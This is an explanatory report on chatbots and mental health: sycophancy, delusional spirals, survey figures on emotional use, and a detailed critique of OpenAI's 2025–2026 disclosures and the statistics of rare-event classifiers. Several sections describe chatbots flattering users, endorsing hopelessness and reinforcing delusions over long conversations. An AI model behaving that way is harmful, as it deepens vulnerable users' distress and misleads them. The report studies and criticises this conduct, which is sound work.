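# Independent verification of AI companies' safety claims and regular public reporting on mental health harms

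## What do companies claim about chatbots and mental health, and why is their word disputed?

A chatbot is a computer program that simulates conversation by replying to what a person types or says. Today's chatbots run on large language models. Developers first train these models on enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage is likely to continue. They then train them on examples that people have written or scored, so that the continuations read as helpful answers. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, can discuss almost any subject. Others are built for narrower purposes, such as breathing exercises or support between therapy appointments. Several US state laws also recognise companion chatbots, meaning those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations.

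As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medical products, had authorized no chatbot for mental health care, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* briefing from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. People still confide in chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his suicide. By then, newspapers had described several users whose delusions grew over weeks of conversation with chatbots. AI companies have responded that newer models and new safeguards make their products safer, but they hold nearly all the evidence: the conversation logs, the test results and the rules for scoring them. Critics have proposed outside audits of these claims, regular public reports on harm to users, and independent investigations when a model behaves badly.

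### How a conversation can make things worse

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. It comes partly from training, because people who score replies tend to prefer the ones that agree with them. No single change eliminates it, and GAO lists several things a company would have to adjust, including the standing instructions it gives the model and the reward signals in training. Commercial pressure can also discourage companies from reducing it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and withdrew its older models, users attached to GPT-4o's warm tone protested. The company brought GPT-4o back and made GPT-5 more sycophantic, as Tangermann recounts in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*.

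Flattery may do little harm in a short exchange, but it is riskier in a long one because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far. Suppose a user suggests that he has found a hidden pattern in the news, and the model agrees and adds detail. The user takes this as independent support and goes further, with nobody else there to object. The model then bases its next answer on both his message and its own earlier reply.

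Jared Moore, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, and colleagues looked for this pattern in nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. They concluded that the user and the chatbot both contribute to the break from reality. The user may do more to start a delusion, while the chatbot acts as a "flywheel" that keeps it going, a term quoted in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The sample can show how such a spiral develops, but it is far too small to show how often one occurs. The press calls these episodes "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis.

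Many delusional spirals do not begin with a request for help. Of nine people interviewed about their own spirals, over half said they had first come to the chatbot for practical work. Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, a Canadian organization that has collected almost 450 such stories, told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5% of the conversations had started with someone seeking therapy. People choose whether to send their stories to Brisson, so the figure is rough. But if it is roughly right, a safeguard that detects only users who ask for therapy will miss most of the people in his files.

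The same qualities can encourage dependence. A chatbot is available at any hour and rarely disagrees, which can make other people seem demanding by comparison. A sympathetic reply to someone with suicidal thoughts can be dangerous if it endorses their hopelessness, and just as much if it omits a crisis referral (a message that points the user to a helpline or other emergency support). Axios' *Chatbots still pose mental health risks* (2026) reports that Mpathic, a Seattle company, found that leading chatbots mostly avoid dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but still struggle when the risk is subtle or builds over a long conversation.

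Distress in a conversation with a chatbot does not prove that the chatbot caused it. Someone already ill may turn to a chatbot at three in the morning, when other help is hard to find. The conversation may help, do nothing, or make matters worse, and a count of distressed users does not separate these outcomes. Reports of people with no psychiatric history who became delusional during heavy use are harder to attribute to existing illness. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* is suitably cautious, saying that the tools "may have caused" AI psychosis in a small number of cases.

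### How many people use chatbots this way, and what they get from it

The best figures for young Americans come from a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. It found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) by RAND, a research organization. RAND estimates that the newer figure represents about 8.2 million people, and notes that it roughly equals the 19.8% who had received professional counseling. GAO opens its November 2026 briefing with the same survey.

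Figures for adults vary more, mainly because the surveys count different things. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. The share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported a much higher number, nearly a third, and almost half among people in severe psychological distress. But that study counted only adults who already used generative AI, and it included coping advice and other help with mental health. About half of US adults use chatbots, so Pew's one in ten adults is roughly one in five users. That adjustment closes a little under half of the gap between the two surveys,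 and the broader question may account for much of the rest. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used a still broader measure and found that over a third of British citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

In RAND's survey, 92% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from chatbots called it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warned that this may reflect flattery more than good guidance. That warning applies to any satisfaction score in this field, because sycophantic replies please users. Among these users, 63% had told nobody, so no parent or clinician could offer a second opinion. There is a stronger sign of benefit in a peer-reviewed study with data from late 2021, where 3% of the chatbot users interviewed said without being asked that the bot had prevented them from attempting suicide. A contributor to *On ChatGPT psychosis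 and LLM sycophancy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, complained that people who bring up chatbot-related suicides never mention this study. The complaint is fair, although the study predates ChatGPT and relies on users' own accounts.

For teenagers with untreated depression, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. Mills Rodrigo cites a government study in which 18.1% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023, and 40% of those received no treatment.

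Even so, the public is doubtful. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that in June 2026, 36% of US adults said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for support with depression, 17% said they do more to help, and a third were unsure. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than any other age group, were the most pessimistic about their effect on loneliness.

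### What the companies claim

A safety claim is a company's checkable statement about how its AI system behaves or how well a safeguard works. Companies make three kinds of safety claims about mental health, and each needs different evidence.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 560,000 people by the Pulitzer Center's count. A frequency claim like this gives a prevalence, the share of users or messages that show a given sign in a given period. To judge it, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI counted as a sign and how many cases its method missed or wrongly included.

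An improvement claim compares a model before and after a fix. The subtitle of the same OpenAI post announced a cut of 65–80% in responses that "fall short of our desired behavior", as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The figure's meaning depends on which conversations the company tested, who graded the replies, what the desired behavior was and how many replies fell short before the fix. If half the replies in a difficult set fell short, an 80% cut still leaves one bad reply in ten, compared with one in a hundred if only one in twenty fell short. Better replies in a test are also not enough to show that users fare better.

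In a safeguard claim, a company says that a protection exists or is coming. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI told CNBC it was making it easier for some users in crisis to reach emergency services and trusted resources. Outsiders can often confirm that such a feature exists by using the product, but it is much harder to establish whether it appears for the right people at the right moment. GAO reports that experts expect some guardrails to be ineffective.

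### Adler's challenge

The statement that set off the public dispute did not fit any of these neatly. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in mid-October 2025 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults, as a way to "treat adult users like adults". Altman said that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and now had "new tools". He gave no figure for this improvement and used it to justify relaxing a restriction.

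Steven Adler replied in The New York Times on 28 October. Adler had spent four years at OpenAI, led its product safety team in 2021 and left in late 2024. He then studied the conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had drawn into about three weeks of paranoid delusion (Fortune, 2025). Adler did not object to erotica as such, but he thought volatile sexual conversations were risky for users who already seemed to be struggling. In 2021 his team had seen signs of intense emotional attachment to chatbots. His main demand was that OpenAI "show its work" if it had good reason to believe that it had fixed the problem, because people deserved more than a company's word.

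OpenAI had published its prevalence estimates the day before. Adler called them a "great first step" but said they lacked a comparison with the rates of the past few months. Showing improvement requires the company to publish the same measure repeatedly, with a method consistent enough to make the figures comparable, so his criticism supports regular reporting. He also argued that OpenAI and its competitors may need to slow down while others invent better safety methods.

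Georgetown Law (2025) published a brief by two former technology chiefs of US consumer protection agencies and a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. They objected that OpenAI had not explained why it counted psychosis and self-harm but not substance abuse, had not described its method in detail, and had not committed to regular updates. OpenAI had itself warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones". The three also asked how independent the clinicians OpenAI consulted were, and what happens when clinical advice conflicts with revenue. In *OpenAI's plans for "erotica" proves why trust isn't enough*, the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, called for binding law instead of voluntary promises.

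Critics can accept OpenAI's figures and still distrust its reporting. The company volunteered that hundreds of thousands of its users may be in crisis each week, so it is not hiding the whole problem. But Adler worried, as he had explained earlier in his newsletter, that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them, so even a series of true statements can mislead. Companies have a financial incentive to be selective, because they earn more when people keep talking to their chatbots.

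Outsiders have little data to check the companies' numbers against. MIT Media Lab's *The chatbot delusion crisis* describes a study of how chatbots worsen symptoms. The MIT researchers had no access to company data, so they had one model play distressed users in conversation with another, drawing on 18 publicly reported cases. Ten months after Adler's essay, Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, told Congress that much of what is known about people's interactions with chatbots still comes from short-term studies or company disclosures.

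### Verifying, reporting and investigating

Demands for openness often treat three different activities as one. Verification means checking a claim against evidence the company did not select. Its most formal version is an audit, a structured examination by an outside party against stated criteria that ends in a written conclusion. An auditor who drew a fresh sample of conversations and asked independent clinicians to grade the replies might find a smaller improvement than the 65–80% measured on the company's own test set. The company's regular bulletins would not reveal that, however often they appeared. But an audit's findings apply only to the model and period it covered, and companies replace their models every few months.

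Regular reporting means publishing the same measures at fixed intervals, which shows trends that a single audit cannot. A jump in these measures in the weeks after a model's release could be the first public warning of a problem. Without checks, however, the same error can appear in every report.

An investigation starts from an incident in which a model's behaviour caused harm or could have. The investigator reconstructs what the user wrote, what the model replied, which safeguards operated and what the company's staff knew. Adler's work on the Brooks conversations was a small private example. An investigation can explain a failure, including one that no published measure counts, but it cannot show how common the failure is. It also offers the best chance of judging whether a chatbot contributed to a particular person's distress.

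Suppose a company reported that conversations with signs of mania had fallen by a third since the last quarter. An auditor might find that the company had narrowed its definition of mania between the two counts. Someone investigating one user's breakdown might also learn that the company's software hadn't flagged him in either quarter, because he wrote about physics and hardly mentioned his mood.

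## What have companies disclosed about users in distress?

OpenAI published two documents about users in distress on 27 October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, a blog post, estimates how many users show signs of distress and how much ChatGPT's responses to them have improved. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a short technical companion, gives test scores for the 15 August version of the model behind ChatGPT and the version that replaced it on 3 October. A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a model.

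### The weekly figures

The post gave only percentages. Platformer, a technology newsletter, turned them into numbers of people by applying them to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

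The rows overlap because one person can show several signs in the same week. The total would be just under 3 million people if nobody showed more than one sign, and 1.2 million if the overlap were complete.

The two suicide percentages measure different things, so dividing one by the other would give a meaningless number. The share of users covers people whose conversations include "explicit indicators" of suicidal planning or intent. The share of messages is broader, covering explicit and implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

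For psychosis and mania, the definitions do seem to match. If the average user sends 70 messages a week, OpenAI's shares imply roughly ten flagged messages for each flagged user. But a few people could be writing hundreds of these messages while many others write one or two, and OpenAI published no breakdown. The breakdown matters because someone in a delusional spiral like Allan Brooks's would be among those writing hundreds.

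A weekly share is also not enough to work out the yearly total. That total would be near 560,000 if the same people show signs of psychosis every week, but many times larger if they are mostly different people each week.

None of these figures measures harm done by ChatGPT. For context, Platformer cited the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy group, which reports that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. This yearly rate for one age group in one country can't be compared directly with a weekly rate for users worldwide. It does show that any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users, whatever the product does.

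### How OpenAI arrived at them

OpenAI began with taxonomies, written guides that define signs of distress and good and bad replies. One covers severe mental health symptoms as well as milder signs such as isolated delusions. Another distinguishes ordinary engagement with the chatbot from attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company asked outside clinicians to review its definitions.

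OpenAI then estimated how often the signs appear in real conversations. A footnote mentions conversations "flagged by our system", so a classifier (an automated program that sorts conversations into categories) evidently identified at least some of them. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change estimates like these considerably.

The taxonomies also guided the new model's training, and OpenAI published two examples of the replies it wanted. In one, a user believes that aircraft are targeting him and putting thoughts in his head. The model tells him that nothing in the sky can do that, acknowledges his fear, takes him through a calming exercise and suggests contacting a professional, a friend or a crisis line. In the other, a user prefers talking to AI over people, and the model replies that it is there to add to what people give, not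 replace them.

Using the same guide to train and grade a model is reasonable if the guide is right. But if the guide leaves out a behavior the model should have, the model will not learn it or be marked down for lacking it.

### The 65–80% improvement

The headline improvement came from one of three sets of results, which differ considerably. The table shows how much undesired replies fell in each. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's published compliance scores, which rose from 27% to 92% for mental health, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

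| Area | Real conversations, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Automated test, against August's GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 94% |

The 65–80% in the post's subtitle comes from the first column, which gives estimates based on real conversations. OpenAI did not disclose the failure rate before or after the update.

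Psychiatrists and psychologists found smaller gains when they reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, which is older than the baseline model in the other two columns. OpenAI wrote that their feedback "echoes" the measurements from real conversations. Both show improvement, but because the baselines and conversations differed, neither can confirm the size of the other's gains.

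OpenAI's figure of "more than 170" experts counts every clinician who wrote ideal replies, analyzed the model's replies, rated their safety or gave general advice. OpenAI did not say how many rated replies, or whether the raters knew which model had written each one. Georgetown Law asked whether the clinicians helped train the model and suspected that they only evaluated the results. Writing ideal replies sounds more like helping with training, but OpenAI did not explain how it used those replies.

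Clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of ratings, which OpenAI reasonably called "fair". With only two possible verdicts, desirable or undesirable, two people flipping coins would agree half the time. The clinicians' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect, or closer to chance if one verdict was much more common than the other. The improvement can still be real, and the clinicians' figures may even understate it, because random grading errors tend to shrink the measured difference between two models. But if experts differ on about a quarter of replies, a score of 92% mostly measures compliance with OpenAI's taxonomy, and clinicians would not all endorse every reply that passed.

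The automated test showed the largest gains, but there is good reason to discount them. Another language model graded the responses, and neither document reports how often it agreed with clinicians. OpenAI also chose hard conversations, and the addendum says it built the tests around cases where its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". Choosing cases this way helps find weaknesses but makes the tests a poor comparison between an old model and a new one.

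If two equally good models each mishandle one reply in ten at random, testing both on only the conversations that the older one mishandled will make the older model look much worse than it is. Those conversations include the effects of its bad luck as well as its real weaknesses, but they were not selected for the newer model's errors. The August model's 27% on mental health may partly reflect this effect, though the documents do not show how much. OpenAI cautioned that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use.

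The addendum's two self-harm tests offer a cleaner comparison because they already existed when the August model came out, so OpenAI can't have built them around that model's failures. The mental health and emotional reliance tests were new, and OpenAI ran them on the August model only afterwards. In the self-harm tests, the share of failing replies fell from 12.6% to 6.7% where users expressed an intent to harm themselves, and from 19.5% to 11% where they asked for instructions. Both rates fell by a little under half, which is close to what the clinicians found. The safest reading of the October evidence is probably that the model really did improve on hard cases, with failures falling by nearer to half than four-fifths.

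These scores also differ from the 77% and 91% that OpenAI gave for suicide and self-harm in the post published the same day. The scores for the other two areas match in both documents once the decimals are dropped. OpenAI may have used a different set of conversations for the post, but it did not explain the discrepancy.

### What OpenAI left out

Outsiders could not repeat the October measurement because OpenAI did not publish the taxonomies, the number of conversations it searched, the week or weeks they came from, or the error rate of the system that flagged them. It also gave no breakdown by age, country or conversation length. It claimed more than 95% "reliability" in long conversations but did not define the term.

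OpenAI also offered no earlier prevalence figures, as Steven Adler complained at the time, and it may have had few. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that while some users were losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

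OpenAI warned that later figures might not be comparable because it expected its taxonomies, its methods and its users' behavior to change, and it said the estimates could move "materially" as a result. One remedy would be to run the old method alongside the new one for a while so that the two series overlap, but OpenAI did not commit to doing this.

### What OpenAI has published since

In October OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. Later system cards include these tests. On the mental health test, OpenAI reported a "slight regression" for GPT-5.1 Instant compared with the October model, although it scored better than the August model. Many of the test conversations are very long and already contain bad replies from older models, so the new model has to recover from a conversation that has gone wrong.

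The same system card introduced early "online measurements" of how people and models behave in actual use. OpenAI said these can detect changes in users' behavior, which a fixed set of test conversations can't. These measurements are the closest OpenAI has come to repeating the October exercise.

In 2026 OpenAI tested its GPT-Live voice models against the older ones. The main model's score rose from 0.89 to 0.96 on self-harm, stayed at 0.90 on mental health, and fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on emotional reliance. The fall deserves some attention because OpenAI had again built the test around the older models' weak spots, which should favor the new model. One would also expect attachment to be a problem with a voice model that is available at any hour.

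OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) uses a different measure from the company's earlier disclosures. The post deals with danger that becomes clear only gradually, over a long conversation or several separate ones. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes on earlier warning signs, called safety summaries. In internal tests, safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations, and by 39% across separate conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

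The 50% figure can't be compared directly with October's 65%, because the 50% is a rise in safe replies and the 65% is a fall in unsafe ones. A 50% rise could mean going from 60% to 90% safe, which removes three-quarters of the unsafe replies, or from 20% to 30%, which removes one-eighth. OpenAI did not publish the starting point. It again claimed safer replies in high-risk scenarios for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, this time compared with GPT-5.6 Sol.

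OpenAI does not appear to have updated the weekly shares of users in distress. In August 2026, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% figure from October 2025. It applied that figure to a newer count of 900 million weekly users, from OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and estimated that more than 1.35 million people were expressing suicidal plans or intent. This estimate was 150,000 higher than the earlier one only because the user count had grown.

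Disclosures about teenagers have mostly concerned features and time spent. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) described alerts to parents when a teenager may be at risk of self-harm, but did not say how many the company had sent. OpenAI published its first report on teenage use on 7 October. According to a Reuters story in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user paused or left within five minutes. Some of these users would have stopped anyway, and the story mentions no comparison group without reminders. Also on 7 October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, challenged OpenAI's teen safeguards with its own tests.

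The table below covers only OpenAI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI may also have published information on these matters.

| OpenAI's measure | Date | Method | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users and messages showing distress | October 2025 | Estimate from real conversations | Apparently not |
| Fall in undesired replies in actual use | October 2025 | Estimate from real conversations | Partly: early online measurements for GPT-5.1 |
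| Clinicians' ratings of replies | October 2025 | More than 1,800 replies, compared with GPT-4o | Apparently not |
| Scores on difficult conversations | October 2025 | Automated grading | Yes, for GPT-5.1 and, with a separate voice test, GPT-Live |
| Safe replies when risk emerges gradually | May 2026 | Internal tests of simulated high-risk conversations | New measure |
| Teenagers' time on ChatGPT and response to break reminders | October 2026 | Usage figures | First report |

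OpenAI has been more willing to retest its models than to update its count of users in distress. Model tests help engineers decide whether a new version is fit for release, but a health department can't use them to find out whether more people are in distress than a year ago.

### The staff who read the conversations

People review ChatGPT messages alongside the automated systems. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" whose job is to go through millions of messages, and reports that the group cannot keep up with the disturbing material. One woman, whom the article calls Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

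In August 2025, OpenAI said that when it detected a user planning to hurt others, it sent the conversation to a small team of human reviewers trained on its usage policies, who could ban the account. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. The main protection for suicidal users was the model's reply, which was supposed to refer them to crisis support.

Reviewers have since taken on a larger role in such cases. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature that lets adults name a friend, relative or caregiver whom the company may notify of danger. Automated systems and trained reviewers both help detect it. If reviewers are as far behind as the Pulitzer Center reports, a warning could arrive too late to help. To judge that risk, outsiders would need to know how many conversations are waiting for review and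 how long they typically wait.

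## How wrong could a published rate be?

In a footnote to its October 2025 post, OpenAI compared its search for users in crisis to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI added that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. The weekly figures depend heavily on how many false alarms it tolerates.

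### Two kinds of error

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Suppose that 0.15% of users express suicidal plans or intent in a given week, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90%. The table shows the results for a million users at two levels of specificity.

| | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99% |
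|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| True cases flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Non-cases flagged | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of all users flagged | 0.235% | 1.13% |
| Share of flags that are right | 57% | 12% |

Even at a specificity of 99.9%, the flagged share is more than one and a half times the true rate, and at 99% it is more than seven times the true rate. Non-cases outnumber cases by over 600 to one, so a tiny error rate among them produces many false flags. Missed cases affect the total much less, because a classifier with 90% sensitivity misses only 150 people.

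Engineers at Pinterest have the same problem when they use language models to estimate how often users see content that breaks the platform's rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views break a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are wrong. When events are rare, errors mostly push the count upward. The Pinterest team therefore doesn't trust a sudden rise until it has rerun the labeling on the same items and sent those that most affect the estimate to specialists.

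Language models that judge mental health conversations can have error rates of a few percent. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compares a model's ratings of chatbot replies with clinicians' ratings. In 3.9% of 1,350 comparisons, the model rated a reply highly harmful, the worst rating, when the clinician did not. That may be tolerable in a test where the model gave about a fifth of the replies that rating. But if 0.15% of users were at risk, a classifier that wrongly flagged 3.9% of users would raise about 26 false alarms for every real case.

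### Working back to the true rate

Anyone who knows both error rates can correct for them. The flagged share consists of the true cases that the classifier caught plus the non-cases that it flagged by mistake. Solving for the true share gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers from the table's middle column, that is (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.0015, which is the 0.15% the example started from. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the error rates have to be estimated from a sample with known correct labels. Companies seldom publish them, and OpenAI published neither. It also did not say whether its 0.15% was the raw share of flagged users or a corrected estimate. If it was the raw share, the true figure could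 be any of these:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True share | Out of 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.30% | 2.4 million |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.11% | 890,000 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.056% | 445,000 |
| 90% | 99.85% | 0% | none |

The formula gives a negative number of suicidal users at any specificity below 99.85%, so an assumed specificity that low must be wrong. OpenAI's footnote shows that its staff understand the problem, and they may already have corrected the figure, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

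Corrections can be large even for common conditions. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to search 2,977 British police incident logs. Correcting for the model's errors lowered the share of incidents with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%, and the share with signs of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, warns that for anything as rare as one case in a thousand, the corrected count "becomes meaningless" unless specificity is nearly perfect.

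Proving near-perfect specificity requires reviewing many conversations. If reviewers checked 3,000 random non-cases and found no false flags, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than about one in 1,000. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000, they would need 30,000. Clinicians could more easily read a sample of the flagged conversations and count how many flags are right, but someone must still search the unflagged ones for missed cases.

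### Messages, people and weeks

A classifier that reads one message at a time gets many chances to make a mistake about the same person. If someone sends 70 harmless messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, that person has a 0.7% chance of at least one false flag that week, nearly five times OpenAI's 0.15%. The published share of users could then rise just because people were writing more.

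Counting messages avoids this problem, but a few heavy users can dominate the result. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point, so single messages may also reveal too little. This is a reason to use classifiers that read whole conversations, although they intrude more on users' privacy.

The yearly rate can be much higher than the weekly rate. With a stable user base, a weekly rate of 0.15% could mean a yearly rate as low as 0.15%, if the same people show signs every week, or as high as 7.8%, if different people do in each of the 52 weeks. Among 800 million users, that is between 1.2 million and 62 million people. The yearly rate equals 7.8% divided by the average number of weeks in which an affected person shows signs, so an average of four weeks would give about 2%.

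A company could settle this by following accounts from week to week, but false alarms also build up over a year. If errors are random across users and weeks, a classifier with a weekly specificity of 99.9% will wrongly flag about 5% of unaffected users at least once in a year. A yearly count therefore needs a better classifier than a weekly count does, or a rule that ignores isolated flags.

### When clinicians disagree

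This arithmetic assumes that somebody knows which cases are true. For suicidal intent expressed in text, a clinician usually makes that judgment, and clinicians often disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies using the same scoring guide. Their agreement scored between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

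The disagreement was systematic, so hiring more raters would not average it away. Some gaps between raters reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists attributed their ratings to different clinical philosophies, which stressed safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. Three raters is a small sample. They also judged replies rather than users, so the finding bears more directly on companies' claims of improvement than on their prevalence figures. But a clinician who judges a user from text alone also lacks the person's history, face and tone of voice.

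Small disagreements about users could greatly change a prevalence estimate. Suppose two clinicians differ on one conversation in a thousand, so that a classifier's specificity is 100% by one clinician's standard and 99.9% by the other's. If the classifier flags 0.15% of conversations and its sensitivity is 90%, the estimated true rate under the second standard is a third of the rate under the first.

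OpenAI warned that changing definitions make trends hard to interpret. A new version of the classifier can have the same effect even if the taxonomy stays the same. In the earlier example, if specificity fell from 99.95% to 99.9%, the flagged share would rise from 0.185% to 0.235%, an apparent increase of 27%. Dobi and colleagues keep checking their labeling model against human judgments for this reason.

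### Distress and harm

To learn whether a chatbot causes any of the distress its users express, researchers need to estimate how the same people would have fared without it or with a different one.

A survey taken at one moment can't show whether AI use causes depression. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers that 20,847 people gave in spring 2025. Daily AI users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Only personal use was linked to depressive symptoms, not use for work or school. They wrote that their results fit AI use causing depression and depression causing AI use equally well, and that neither might be true.

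Medical records let researchers examine individual cases more closely. PsyPost reports that a Danish team searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for the illness of 38 patients. That is 0.07% of them, the same as OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis and mania, though the two numbers measure different things. The Danish count is probably low, because it includes only patients whose clinicians learned of their chatbot use and recorded it. But some of the 38 might have gotten worse without using a chatbot.

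*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 reports from people who chose to describe such harms. About a third mentioned previous mental illness, and the researchers recorded a suspected first episode of a new illness in 45%. Reports like these help clinicians recognize the pattern. They can also suggest how a chatbot might feed a delusion, but they can't establish that it does, as the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* points out.

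Following people over time can show whether heavy use or lower well-being came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. But people who were still heavily engaged a year later reported lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with others in person.

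The order of events remains uncertain even here, because the researchers measured current use, time with others and final well-being in the same follow-up survey. Unhappy people may have withdrawn from company before turning to the chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample had dropped out. The influence may also run both ways. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app maker's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which chatbot use and loneliness each predicted the other.

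### What the experiments found

Random assignment removes this ambiguity because chance decides who uses what, but what an experiment can show still depends on its comparison group. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people who used chatbots in different ways. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that none of the groups abstained, so the trial can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

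For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly. People became more attached to the versions that sought a relationship more strongly. Sadness at parting, for example, was six points higher on a 100-point scale with these versions than with the others. But how strongly the model sought a relationship had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

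The same trial assigned some people to discuss personal matters and others to discuss politics. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between people). They did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm. This second comparison is weaker because the researchers did not assign people to those two groups at random.

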